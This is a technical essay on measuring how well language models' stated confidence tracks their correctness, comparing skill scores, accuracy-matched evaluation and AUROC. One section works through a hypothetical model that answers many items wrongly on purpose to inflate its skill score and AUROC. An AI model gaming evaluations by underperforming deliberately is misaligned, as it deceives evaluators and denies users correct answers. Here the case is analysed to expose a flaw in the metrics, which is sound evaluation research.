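Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, also report a "Brier skill score", but it isn't a comparison with a base rate. Their benchmark replays the news from January to March 2026 day by day, and models forecast the answers to 330 questions about events. A model can name up to five possible outcomes for each question, with probabilities that add up to at most 1. Its score on a question is

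1 − Σ (p(o) − y(o))²,

where the sum runs over the outcomes it named and the true one, p(o) is the probability it gave to outcome o, and y(o) is 1 for the true outcome and 0 for the others. A certain right answer scores 1, a certain wrong answer scores −1, and naming nothing scores 0.

This measure is a skill score whose reference is abstention, which has a penalty of 1 for every model and every question. Because the reference is constant, the measure ranks models by their raw multi-outcome Brier scores and, as Goel and colleagues prove, stays proper.

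Its zero means something quite different, however. If a model names one outcome per question with constant confidence c and has accuracy a, its average score is 2ac − c², or

a² − (c − a)².

GPT 5.5, the best model Goel and colleagues tested, was right on 25% of questions. A model with that accuracy would score 0.0625 by stating a confidence of 0.25 every time, although its skill against its own accuracy would be zero. If it gave the same confidence every time, it would score below zero only by stating more than 0.50. Goel and colleagues report that the open-weight models scored below zero in their standard set-ups, so those models would have scored better by abstaining. These scores are little help in judging whether the models' confidence separated good forecasts from bad. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* uses the same name for the older measure, which takes the base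 rate as its reference, so the two benchmarks' figures are not comparable.

### The ratio does not always reward honesty

A skill score can be improper even when it is built from a proper score. This happens because the in-sample reference depends on the outcomes, so the same penalty counts for more under some outcomes than under others.

Take a test of ten items. A model knows that eight of its first nine answers are right and one is wrong, and it has a 50% chance of being right on the tenth. If the tenth answer is right, accuracy will be 0.9 and the reference score 0.09. If it is wrong, they will be 0.8 and 0.16. The model's expected loss of skill from the tenth item is proportional to

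0.5(1 − c)²/0.09 + 0.5c²/0.16,

which is lowest at c = 0.16/(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.64. The model does best by stating 0.64 when its true chance is 0.50.

The incentive to misstate a probability shrinks quickly as the test gets larger. If 89 of the other 99 answers are right, the best probability to state is 0.521, and if 899 of the other 999 are right, it is 0.502. Gneiting and Raftery credit Murphy (1973) with the general result that the benefit of misstating a probability becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Like Jolliffe and Stephenson, they reject a later claim that the Brier skill score is exactly proper.

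Jolliffe and Stephenson note that the problem disappears if the base rate r comes from other data and the reference score is the fixed number r(1 − r). But if the evaluator instead scores the constant forecast r on the test items, the denominator is r² + a(1 − 2r), which again depends on the test outcomes. *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) defines the skill score in this second way and calls it improper, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

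Winkler proposed a different repair in *Evaluating Probabilities* (1994). He rescaled each item separately and then averaged. With a reference r chosen in advance, the quadratic version of an item's score is

[(r − z)² − (c − z)²] / T,

where T is (1 − r)² if c is at least r, and r² if c is below r. T is the gain that a perfect forecast on the same side of r would bring, and it doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. An honest model with a true chance p expects ((p − r)/(1 − r))² when p is above r and ((p − r)/r)² when p is below it. Any other statement has a lower expected score. (The formula that Lai and colleagues print has the stated confidence in the divisor where the perfect forecast belongs, apparently a misprint. As printed, it would not reward honesty.)

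When r is each model's own accuracy, A scores (0.5625 + 0.25)/2 = 0.406 and B scores 0. If r is instead 0.75 for both models, each scores exactly 0.36. Winkler's version fixes the incentive, but the models' ranking still depends on the choice of reference.

Winkler also hoped to make scores more comparable between situations, and the evidence from weather forecasts is encouraging but thin. He scored rain forecasts for 20 American cities from 1966 to 1983. According to Lai and colleagues, how often it rained had a correlation of 0.87 with the Brier score, 0.76 with the ordinary skill score and 0.44 with Winkler's score. Lai and colleagues then compared the two skill measures for six cities from 2005 to 2009, using the rain frequency of the previous three years as the reference. When they fitted lines against rain frequency, the slope was 0.95 for the ordinary skill scores and 0.12 for Winkler's.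 Six cities is a small sample, and nobody knows how strongly true skill should vary with rainfall, so the flatter line doesn't prove that Winkler's measure is better.

The repair also makes the score less stable when the event is very rare or very common. Lai and colleagues found much wider confidence intervals for cities where it rained on fewer than 10% of days. For language models, the same problem arises when accuracy is high. With r = 0.95, a right answer at confidence 0.99 scores 0.96 and a wrong one scores (0.9025 − 0.9801)/0.0025 ≈ −31, so one such mistake cancels more than 30 right answers.

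### Small samples and very accurate models

The in-sample reference has a second advantage over the model, because the evaluator computes it from the outcomes it is meant to predict. If items are independent, a(1 − a) computed from n items averages 1 − 1/n times its true value. A model with no skill therefore has an average skill score of about −1/n instead of 0. This bias is −0.02 with 50 items and −0.005 with 200, too small to matter in most comparisons.

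A single sample can be off by more than the average bias. When model B gets 186 of 200 items right, as in the earlier example, its skill is −0.014 against the in-sample reference and exactly 0 against an outside accuracy of 0.90. Multiplying the in-sample reference by n/(n − 1) removes the average bias but doesn't correct for chance variation in a single sample. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, recommend using independent data for the reference where they exist, and otherwise cross-validation, which keeps the items used to set the reference separate from the items it is scored on.

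High accuracy is a much bigger problem, because the denominator shrinks towards zero. Suppose a model gets 198 of 200 items right and always states 0.99. Its Brier score is 0.0099 and its skill is 0. If it had stated 0.5 on one of its two wrong answers, its skill would be 0.37. For a model with 60% accuracy, the same reduction in penalty would raise skill by 0.015.

The skill score magnifies calibration errors in the same way. A model with 99% accuracy that always states 0.89 is ten points too cautious and has a skill of −1.01. The same ten-point error lowers the skill of a model with 60% accuracy by only 0.04. Hamill and Juras describe this for rare weather, where a modest error can make skill negative because the constant forecast is very good. If a model gets everything right, the reference score is zero, so the ratio is undefined.

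I would not read much into a skill score from a test with only a handful of wrong answers.

### Pooling easy and hard questions

Hamill and Juras illustrate the next fault with an imaginary planet that has two islands, one warm and one cold, where nobody can forecast the weather beyond each island's usual climate. The event to predict is a temperature above zero, and the simulated forecasts are random draws from each island's own climate. The forecasts have no skill when each island is scored separately. When Hamill and Juras pooled 40,000 days from each island and used the overall frequency of 50% as the reference, the forecasts appeared skilful, and their apparent skill grew with the difference between the two climates.

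The same thing can happen with model A. Suppose all the items to which it assigns a confidence of 0.9 are about geography, and all those to which it assigns 0.3 are arithmetic. Its confidence then equals its accuracy in each subject, so its skill is 0 within each subject but 0.375 on the whole test.

Whether that 0.375 is false skill depends on what the user already knows. A user who can see each question's subject could keep a table of A's accuracy by subject and would learn nothing more from A's confidence, but a user whose questions are unlabelled would learn a good deal from it. The islands example is different because a forecaster always knows which island the forecast is for.

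Hamill and Juras propose two corrections. One computes the reference score from each group's own base rate and averages these scores before dividing. The other computes skill within each group and averages the results. Both give A a skill of 0 here, but they can disagree. Suppose a model answers the easy half of a test with 95% accuracy and the hard half with 50%. It identifies every mistake in the easy half and states 0.5 throughout the hard half. Averaging the reference scores first gives a skill of 1 − 0.125/0.149 = 0.16, because the easy half's reference score is small. Averaging the skills gives 0.5. Averaging the skills treats the groups equally, but skill is again unstable at high accuracy, and Hamill and Juras concede that outliers can distort the result when groups are small.

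They also suggest an easy check before any comparison, which is to see whether a forecaster meant to have no skill scores zero. For a language model, this means replacing each stated confidence with the model's accuracy on that type of question.

### The difference in place of the ratio

Many of these faults come from the division. Subtracting the model's score from the reference score gives

a(1 − a) − Brier = resolution − reliability error,

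which is 0.09 for A and 0 for B. The log version is 0.205 nats for A and 0 for B.

For a fixed set of answers, the difference is proper in a sample of any size, because the stated confidence doesn't affect a(1 − a). In the ten-item test above, the best confidence to state on the last item is again 0.50. The difference is also stable at high accuracy. In the test with 198 right answers, lowering the confidence on one wrong answer changes the difference by 0.004 and the ratio by 0.37. An interval for the difference also doesn't have to allow for chance variation in a denominator.

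The drawback of the difference is that accuracy limits resolution, so B would only tie with A even if its confidence scores identified all its mistakes. The ratio would then be 1 for B and 0.375 for A, which describes much better how well each model's confidence identifies its errors. The difference measures how much penalty the confidence removes per answer, while the ratio measures how much of the possible improvement the model achieves. Pooling easy and hard questions inflates both measures.

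More drastically, Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest dropping the word "skill" and just presenting the scores, since forecasting systems can still be ranked by comparing them in pairs. This is good advice when all the forecasters predict the same events. But when models rate their own answers, the resulting ranking again mixes accuracy with self-knowledge.

The difference is safer than the ratio for testing whether one model beats another, particularly above about 95% accuracy. The ratio is easier to read, and reporting it alongside the difference does little harm when the models make many mistakes on the test.

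### When a model makes mistakes on purpose

Deliberate mistakes can raise a model's skill score as well as improve its Brier score. Suppose model B picks 40% of the items at random, answers them wrongly on purpose and states a confidence of 0 on each. On the other 60% it still states 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. Its accuracy falls to 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Each deliberate mistake has a squared error of 0, so the model's Brier score is 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.054, while the reference score rises to 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.248.

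| | Model B | Model B with deliberate mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.054 |
| Brier skill | 0 | 0.78 |
| Resolution − reliability error | 0 | 0.194 |
| Log score | 0.325 | 0.195 |
| Log skill | 0 | 0.72 |

Everything except accuracy improves. Winkler's version doesn't help, since B's score still rises from 0 to 0.40 with r held at 0.90. A larger sample doesn't help either, because the gain comes from changing the outcomes, and every stated confidence in the example is honest.

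Deliberately answering wrong is only slightly harder with multiple choice. If B's favourite option is right 90% of the time and the other three are equally likely, an option B picks to be wrong is still right one time in 30. B can honestly state a confidence of 0.033 on the items where it does this. Its accuracy is then 55%, its Brier score 0.067 and its skill 0.73.

This problem can arise without deliberate gaming of the scores. If B replied "I don't know" to the same 40% of items, and the evaluator marked those replies wrong with a confidence of 0, every number in the right-hand column would be the same. A weaker model that replied this way only to questions it couldn't answer would get similar figures without discarding any right answers. Both the Brier score and the skill score therefore need to be reported with accuracy. Accuracy shows that B's right answers have fallen from 900 per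 thousand to 540, but finding out why requires reading the answers.

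## Comparing models on matched sets of right and wrong answers

An evaluator can equalize two models' accuracy before comparing their confidence, instead of computing skill scores. Yang and colleagues propose three ways to do this, which they call *accuracy-controlled evaluation* (ACE). In their experiments on pairs of open models, the model with better raw calibration often had worse calibration after matching. Such a reversal may occur because the raw score made the more accurate model look better calibrated than it was. The matching itself may also cause it, because two of the three methods can make a perfectly calibrated model look badly calibrated.

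### The argument for matching

Yang and colleagues begin with two idealised models that have the same distribution of confidence on right answers and the same distribution on wrong answers, but one model is right more often. They call this assumption *shared conditional confidence*. The Brier score then changes linearly with accuracy, as it does when confidence is fixed, and the more accurate model gets the better score as long as the average squared error is larger on wrong answers than on right ones.

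To get a similar result for ECE, they also assume that both models are overconfident in every bin, which makes ECE equal to mean confidence minus accuracy. If mean confidence is μ₁ on right answers and μ₀ on wrong ones, then

ECE = aμ₁ + (1 − a)μ₀ − a = μ₀ − a(1 − μ₁ + μ₀).

For example, if μ₁ stays at 0.9 and μ₀ at 0.7, ECE falls from 0.30 at 50% accuracy to 0.06 at 80%.

They offer this as an illustration and don't claim that real models differ only in accuracy. Their evidence that accuracy matters in practice is a correlation of −0.67 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45) between the gap in accuracy and the gap in ECE, across 40 combinations of model pair and dataset. The more accurate model tended to have the lower ECE. Higher accuracy can bring a real improvement in calibration, so the correlation doesn't show that the lower ECE was misleading.

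Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, had already warned against reading calibration figures in isolation. They showed that trivial recalibration methods can look like the best available unless a paper also reports a score such as the log score. They recommend reporting this additional score on the same answers, whereas ACE changes which answers are counted or how much weight they get.

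### How the three methods work

The strictest method, *instance-aligned* comparison, keeps only the items that both models got right or both got wrong, and computes the Brier score and ECE on those. Both models then have the same accuracy, which is the number of items both got right divided by the number kept. Yang and colleagues also separately examine the items both models got wrong, to see which model is more confident in its wrong answers.

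*Distribution-aligned* comparison keeps every item but changes how much each answer counts. To bring a model's accuracy from a to the weaker model's accuracy t, the evaluator weights each right answer by t/a and each wrong answer by (1 − t)/(1 − a). If model A is 60% accurate and model B is 90% accurate, each of B's right answers gets a weight of 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67 and each of its wrong answers gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4.

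*Candidate-aligned* comparison pools both models' answers to each question. Each model then assigns every pooled answer a probability of being right, including those only the other model gave. The Brier score is the mean squared error of all these probabilities.

### How often the rankings reversed

Yang and colleagues tested 14 model configurations from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS families, arranged in eight pairs. Three pairs compared a small model with a larger one from the same family, and five compared the same model when it reasoned at length before answering and when it reasoned little or not at all. The questions came from five datasets, two of factual questions and three of reasoning problems, with 198 to 2,841 questions each.

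They obtained confidence in three ways. First, they asked the model for a number from 0 to 100. Second, they asked it whether the answer was true or false and read off the probability it assigned to "true". Third, they generated ten answers to the same question and took the share that agreed with the first answer.

Eight pairs of models, five datasets and three kinds of confidence make 120 combinations. With two metrics and three matching methods, this gives 720 comparisons. In 265 of them (37%), the model with the worse raw score had the better matched score. Of these reversals, 122 persisted in at least 95% of paired bootstrap samples, which redraw the questions to show how much a result depends on chance. A stricter criterion requires the raw and matched intervals to both exclude zero, with opposite signs, under at least one matching method. Of the 120 combinations, 31 met this criterion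 for ECE and 45 met it for the Brier score.

Reversals became much more common once the accuracy gap passed 0.1, but their frequency didn't keep rising as the gap grew further. They also occurred when answers could earn partial credit. On an instruction-following test and a programming test, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on the raw scores, but worse on both the instance-aligned and distribution-aligned scores.

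The same two models' stated confidence on 1,500 trivia questions shows how a reversal happens. The smaller model answered 41.4% of the questions correctly and the larger 71.7%.

| Comparison | Brier, 7B | Brier, 72B | ECE, 7B | ECE, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.312 | 0.205 | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Items with the same outcome | 0.257 | 0.267 | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| 72B reweighted to 41.4% accuracy | 0.312 | 0.387 | 0.328 | 0.400 |
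| Common pool of answers | 0.279 | 0.183 | 0.284 | 0.186 |

The larger model does clearly better on the raw scores and in the common pool. It does clearly worse after reweighting and very slightly worse on the items with the same outcome.

The matched set contains 1,003 questions. The published accuracies imply that the larger model alone got about 475 of the 497 discarded questions right. Discarding them removes more than half of the smaller model's mistakes and over two-fifths of the larger model's right answers, which leaves both models with an accuracy of about 60%. Unsurprisingly, the smaller model then looks less overconfident than before, and the larger model looks more overconfident.

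### What matching does to calibrated models

Suppose a model's confidence score is 0.9 on half of its answers and 0.7 on the other half, and that 90% of the first half and 70% of the second are right. The model's accuracy is 80% and its ECE is zero. To compare it with a model at 50% accuracy, the evaluator weights each right answer by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each wrong answer by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

| Stated confidence | Weight on right answers | Weight on wrong answers | Share right after weighting |
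|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 × 0.625 = 0.281 | 0.05 × 2.5 = 0.125 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 × 0.625 = 0.219 | 0.15 × 2.5 = 0.375 | 0.37 |

The gaps between confidence and weighted accuracy are 0.208 and 0.332. The two groups now account for 0.406 and 0.594 of the total weight, so the ECE is 0.406 × 0.208 + 0.594 × 0.332 = 0.28. A perfectly calibrated model now looks 28 points overconfident, although its answers and confidence scores have not changed.

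This happens because a calibrated confidence already reflects the model's accuracy. At any stated confidence, the odds that an answer is right are the model's overall odds, a/(1 − a), multiplied by how much more often that confidence occurs on right answers than on wrong ones. Reweighting from 80% to 50% changes the overall odds from 4 to 1 and doesn't affect the other factor, so it divides the odds at every confidence by four. At a confidence of 0.9, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 2.25 to 1, a probability of 0.69. For the same reason, two models that differ in accuracy can't both be calibrated under shared conditional confidence. If the stronger model is calibrated, the weaker one is overconfident, and its worse raw score partly reflects that.

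Keeping only the items that both models get right or both get wrong can distort calibration in the opposite direction. Two calibrated models that always state 0.7 confidence and make their mistakes independently are both right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of items and both wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Among the 58% that remain, accuracy is 0.49/0.58 = 0.845, so both models look underconfident by 0.145. If they made their mistakes on exactly the same items, the evaluator would discard nothing and both would look calibrated. A model's matched score therefore depends partly on which model it is compared with.

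Comparing models A and B, which are both perfectly calibrated, shows how much the choice of method matters. For the shared outcomes, the table assumes that B is right on 90% of the items A gets right and 90% of the items A gets wrong.

| Comparison | Brier, A | Brier, B | ECE, A | ECE, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.150 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 |
| Items with the same outcome | 0.133 | 0.065 | 0.207 | 0.031 |
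| B reweighted to 60% accuracy | 0.150 | 0.330 | 0 | 0.300 |
| A reweighted to 90% accuracy | 0.135 | 0.090 | 0.188 | 0 |

On ECE, the models tie in the raw comparison, B wins on shared outcomes, and reweighting favours whichever model keeps its own accuracy. The Brier ranking also depends on the target accuracy. A's mean penalty is 0.13 on right answers and 0.18 on wrong ones, while B's is 0.01 and 0.81. At a target accuracy t, A therefore scores 0.18 − 0.05t and B scores 0.81 − 0.80t. The scores are equal at t = 0.84, with A better below that target and B better above it. A would therefore win at a target of 60% and B at 90%, and nothing about the two models makes one of those targets fairer than the other.

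Comparing confidence on the items that both models got wrong has a similar problem. A calibrated model is sometimes wrong at high confidence, and if it is very accurate, most of its mistakes may be high-confidence ones. A's average confidence on its mistakes is 0.375 and B's is 0.9, yet neither is overconfident. A user may still want to know that B's confidence scores don't distinguish its mistakes from its correct answers, but this is a failure of discrimination rather than overconfidence.

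The items that instance-aligned comparison discards may be informative too. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained small predictors to tell from a model's internal activations whether the model would answer a question correctly, and compared them with predictors that used another model's activations on the same question. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. Across all questions, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. On questions that only one model answered correctly, they gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics.

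That test also selects questions by outcome, which puts the other model's activations at a disadvantage, because anything that predicts the other model's success on these questions predicts this model's failure. The same selection applied in mathematics, but this model's own activations showed no advantage there, so the factual result is unlikely to be only an artefact. It suggests that instance-aligned comparison discards some of the best evidence of self-knowledge.

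### The forecaster's dilemma

Forecasting researchers know the general problem from public debates about crashes and storms, where people ask afterwards who predicted the disaster and ignore the occasions when nothing happened. If forecasts are judged only when disasters occur, always predicting disaster is a good strategy. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) studies how this selection affects scores.

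In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a forecaster gave the best possible prediction of a number, and an "extremist" always added 2.5 to that prediction. Over 10,000 cases, the forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. When only the cases where the number turned out to be in its top 5% were scored, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 against the forecaster's 2.12. Real forecasts of American economic growth from 1985 to 2011 showed the same effect. The model that was best over all quarters did worse than the simplest one when only the quarters with very low growth were scored.

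They also give the general rule. If a score's weight depends on the outcome, forecasters do best by multiplying their true probabilities by the weights and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For a model with a true chance p of being right, and weights w₁ on right answers and w₀ on wrong ones, the best confidence to state is

w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p)).

With the weights 0.625 and 2.5, a model with a 0.9 chance of being right gets its best expected Brier score by stating 0.69, the same figure as in the table above. Keeping only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong is also a form of weighting. If two models with 70% accuracy make independent mistakes, a right answer stays in the comparison with probability 0.7 and a wrong one with probability 0.3, so the best confidence to state for an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right is 0.845. Although the Brier score is proper,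 after either kind of matching a model no longer gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right.

A related problem occurs in clinical risk models when developers increase the share of patients with a rare disease in the training data. According to *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, the resulting models rank patients no better and greatly overestimate the risk of disease. In ACE, the rebalancing distorts the test rather than the model, but in both cases the predicted probabilities reflect a different base rate from the outcomes.

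Lerch and colleagues point out that the dilemma is mildest when outcomes are highly predictable, and the same holds for model confidence. Reweighting the answers so that 50% are right instead of 80% lowers the share right only to 0.96 among answers given a confidence of 0.99, but to 0.37 among those given 0.7. A model whose confidence is justified and nearly always close to 0 or 1 would therefore lose little from matching.

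A calibrated model still looks calibrated when answers are selected by stated confidence instead of by whether they were right. For example, an evaluator worried about confident mistakes can take every answer with a stated confidence of at least 0.9 and count how many are right. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) also avoids selecting cases by outcome, and instead uses the scoring function to emphasise a range of values.

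### How much the reversals prove

Yang and colleagues state that reweighting assumes *conditional exchangeability*, which means that confidence on right answers and on wrong answers would stay comparable if accuracy changed. But a calibrated model would have to violate this assumption. If the questions became harder and its accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, it would have to lower its confidence, so its confidence on right or wrong answers would change.

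They justify the weights by analogy with medical and social research, where a *confounder* is something that affects both who receives a treatment and how the person fares. In their analogy, the choice of model is the treatment and correctness is the confounder. But correctness is a result of which model answers, not a cause of it, so adjusting for it can remove real differences between the models along with the distortion.

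The finding about accuracy gaps above 0.1 also leaves open whether raw scores are biased towards accurate models or reweighting is biased against them. Either bias would make reversals more common when the gap is large, the second because the weights are then further from 1. The bootstrap can't separate these explanations, because it measures how much the results vary with the questions sampled, not whether the method is fair.

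Still, ACE presents its methods as complementary diagnostics to read together, not as complete solutions, and says that a disagreement shows which choice of alignment matters. That use is reasonable, but the paper's recommendation to make the distribution-aligned score the default, with the instance-aligned score as a check, is harder to defend. The two scores agreed in 79.2% of combinations on whether the raw ECE ranking reversed, but both condition on correctness, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

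Reweighting may be most informative when it doesn't change which model has the lower ECE. Lowering an overconfident model's accuracy raises its ECE, so reweighting puts the stronger model at a disadvantage, and a lower ECE despite this is good evidence of better calibration. On the MMLU-Pro exam questions, for example, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.230, compared with 0.448 for the smaller model. Reweighting raised the larger model's ECE to 0.436, which was still slightly lower. The evidence that the larger model's confidence is better calibrated is therefore stronger on these questions than on the trivia questions.

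### Rating a common pool of answers

In candidate-aligned comparison, both models rate the same pool of answers. The objection to conditioning on outcomes doesn't apply, because the evaluator neither selects nor weights answers by whether they are right. Whether an answer is right doesn't depend on which model rates it, so both models are scored against the same outcomes, like two weather forecasters predicting rain for the same days, and the uncertainty term cancels when their scores are compared. The score also stays proper for each rating.

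However, the pool measures a different skill, how well a model judges proposed answers, and a model that can solve the problem has a large advantage at this. In the earlier square-root question, the right answer was 85 and a rounding slip led to 107. Suppose one model answers 85, and rates 85 at 0.9 and 107 at 0.05. Another answers 107, and rates 85 at 0.1 and 107 at 0.8. The first model's penalties are 0.01 and 0.0025. The second model's are 0.81 and 0.64, so a single slip gives it two large penalties. Accuracy no longer changes the outcomes a model is scored on, but it can still change the ratings.

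*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) supports this reading. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's exam answers were right. When the models could see the answers, Qwen predicted both its own correctness and Llama's better than Llama did. In another comparison, the two models were about equally good at predicting Qwen's correctness, and the same was true for Llama's. Neither result suggests that a model has much special knowledge of its own answers. A high score on a common pool may therefore reflect knowledge of the subject more than self-knowledge.

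The pool can also hide overconfidence that appears only when a model rates its own replies. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models the same exam answers, both as the model's own reply and as part of the user's message. When the answer was shown as the model's own, the average stated percentage was 18 points higher and the Brier score was 0.195 worse. When the models stated their confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high", the differences were 27 points and 0.252. An evaluator who presents every pooled answer as someone else's will probably see less overconfidence than a user does in an ordinary chat.

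Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also had each model rate all four options of every question, so exactly a quarter of the rated answers were right for every model. A constant rating of 0.25 would have a Brier score of 0.1875. In the ordinary chat format, the six models' stated percentages scored between 0.25 and 0.70, so every model did worse than the constant. This pool of answers also has the advantage of staying the same when the evaluator adds another model, whereas ACE's pool changes with each pair. But it includes many options that no model would have chosen, and a model's ratings of those are little help in judging whether to trust the answers it gives.

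## Measures of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

Reweighting right and wrong answers can change a model's Brier score and ECE even though its confidence stays the same. It doesn't affect a measure that only compares right answers with wrong ones, because the right answers all share one weight and the wrong answers all share another. The most common measure of this kind is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.

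### Comparing pairs of answers

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model's confidence is higher on a randomly chosen right answer than on a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness. The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, for every possible threshold.

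Model A answers 1,000 items, 600 of them correctly. Its confidence is 0.9 on 450 of the right answers (75%) and 50 of the 400 wrong ones (12.5%), and 0.3 on the rest. If each right answer is paired with each wrong one, the right answer has the higher confidence in 0.75 × 0.875 = 65.6% of pairs, and the two tie in 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 0.875 = 31.3%. AUROC counts each tie as half, so A's AUROC is 0.656 + 0.313/2 ≈ 0.81. Model B's confidence is 0.9 on every item, so every pair ties and its AUROC is 0.5.

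The overconfident version of A also has an AUROC of 0.81, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. It therefore doesn't measure calibration. A model's accuracy doesn't limit its AUROC. If B gave every wrong answer lower confidence than every right one, its AUROC would be 1, while its resolution could not exceed 0.09.

### Each model sorts different answers

Two models' AUROCs aren't fully comparable, because each model has its own set of right and wrong answers, and right answers are easier to tell from wrong ones in some sets than in others.

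Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on half of the items and a 5% chance on the other half, and always states its true chance. Its AUROC is 0.95. Its developers then raise its chance of being right on the hard half to 60%. Its accuracy rises from 50% to 77.5%, but its AUROC falls to 0.75, even though it still states its true chance on every item. The AUROC falls because most of the model's mistakes are now on questions it has a 60% chance of getting right, and these are harder to flag than mistakes on questions it had only a 5% chance of getting right.

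A model can also make its right and wrong answers easier to separate by making deliberate mistakes. If B does this on 40% of the items, as in the earlier example, its AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.93.

A very accurate model gives few wrong answers, so each one has a large effect on its AUROC. If 4 of 200 answers are wrong, moving one of them from the lowest confidence to the highest lowers the AUROC by 0.25. If 80 are wrong, the same move lowers it by 0.0125.

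### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

Psychologists who study *metacognition*, people's knowledge of their own thinking, have found that the AUROC usually rises as a task gets easier. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain why with an extreme case. Someone who guesses at random between two options cannot tell the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones, however good their self-knowledge. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, found that the AUROC rose by an average of 2.29 standard deviations, a very large increase, between the hardest and easiest conditions in three sets of experiments where people chose between two options.

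The usual remedy comes from *signal detection theory*. Consider a model that has to label sentences as positive or negative. The theory treats each sentence as producing a single quantity of internal evidence, with some random variation. The evidence from positive sentences and the evidence from negative ones follow two bell curves of equal width, and the model answers "positive" when the evidence is above a cut-off. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"). An evaluator estimates it from the answers alone:

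d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it labels positive. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, d′ = z(0.84) − z(0.16) ≈ 1 − (−1) = 2.

Evidence far from the cut-off is more trustworthy than evidence close to it. An ideal observer would base its confidence on that distance, so d′ and the cut-off together fix how well its confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. With the cut-off midway between the peaks, the calculation gives these values:

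| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

*Meta-d′* is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. The *M-ratio* is meta-d′ divided by d′. If a model has a d′ of 2 but an AUROC of only 0.66, its meta-d′ is about 1 and its M-ratio is about 0.5.

An M-ratio of 1 means the confidence reflects all the evidence that went into the answer. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of that evidence. A ratio above 1 means the confidence reflects something that did not influence the answer, as when a person notices a mistake just after replying. Every ideal observer has a ratio of 1 regardless of its d′, so psychologists expected the ratio to remove the effect of accuracy.

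In people, the M-ratio mostly corrects for differences in accuracy. In Rahnev's data, it fell by 0.18 standard deviations from the hardest condition to the easiest, so it overcorrects slightly. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ instead of dividing overcorrected more, by 0.58 standard deviations. But the ratio is noisy. Its reliability between testing days was only 0.42 with 400 trials, although some of the variation between days may be real change in the people, which a fixed model would not show. Fleming and Lau also warn that the ratio can take extreme values when d′ is small.

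### Does the M-ratio work for language models?

In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) recommend the M-ratio for AI systems wherever it applies. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three two-choice tasks: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on at least 10,000 sentences per task. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90.

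The AUROC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the AUROC differed between tasks while the M-ratio did not differ significantly. Mistral had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC on speech and writing than DeepSeek had on positive and negative sentences.

That comparison varies both the model and the task, and Servajean and Servajean chose it to illustrate the problem. When they compared models on the same task, the AUROC and the M-ratio generally agreed, even for the deleted "the", where GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of the other two models. Their results are a good argument against comparing AUROCs between tasks, but weaker evidence against comparing two models' AUROCs on the same items.

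Researchers have recently challenged the ratio's independence from accuracy. Rahnev found that it overcorrects slightly for accuracy, and *Measuring metacognitive performance* reports a weak dependence.

A more basic difficulty is that most questions people ask a language model have more than two possible answers. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes one workaround, turning multiple-choice questions into two-way choices. For open-ended questions, Servajean and Servajean say that evaluators can treat "right" and "wrong" as the two categories, but that this may break the theory's assumptions.

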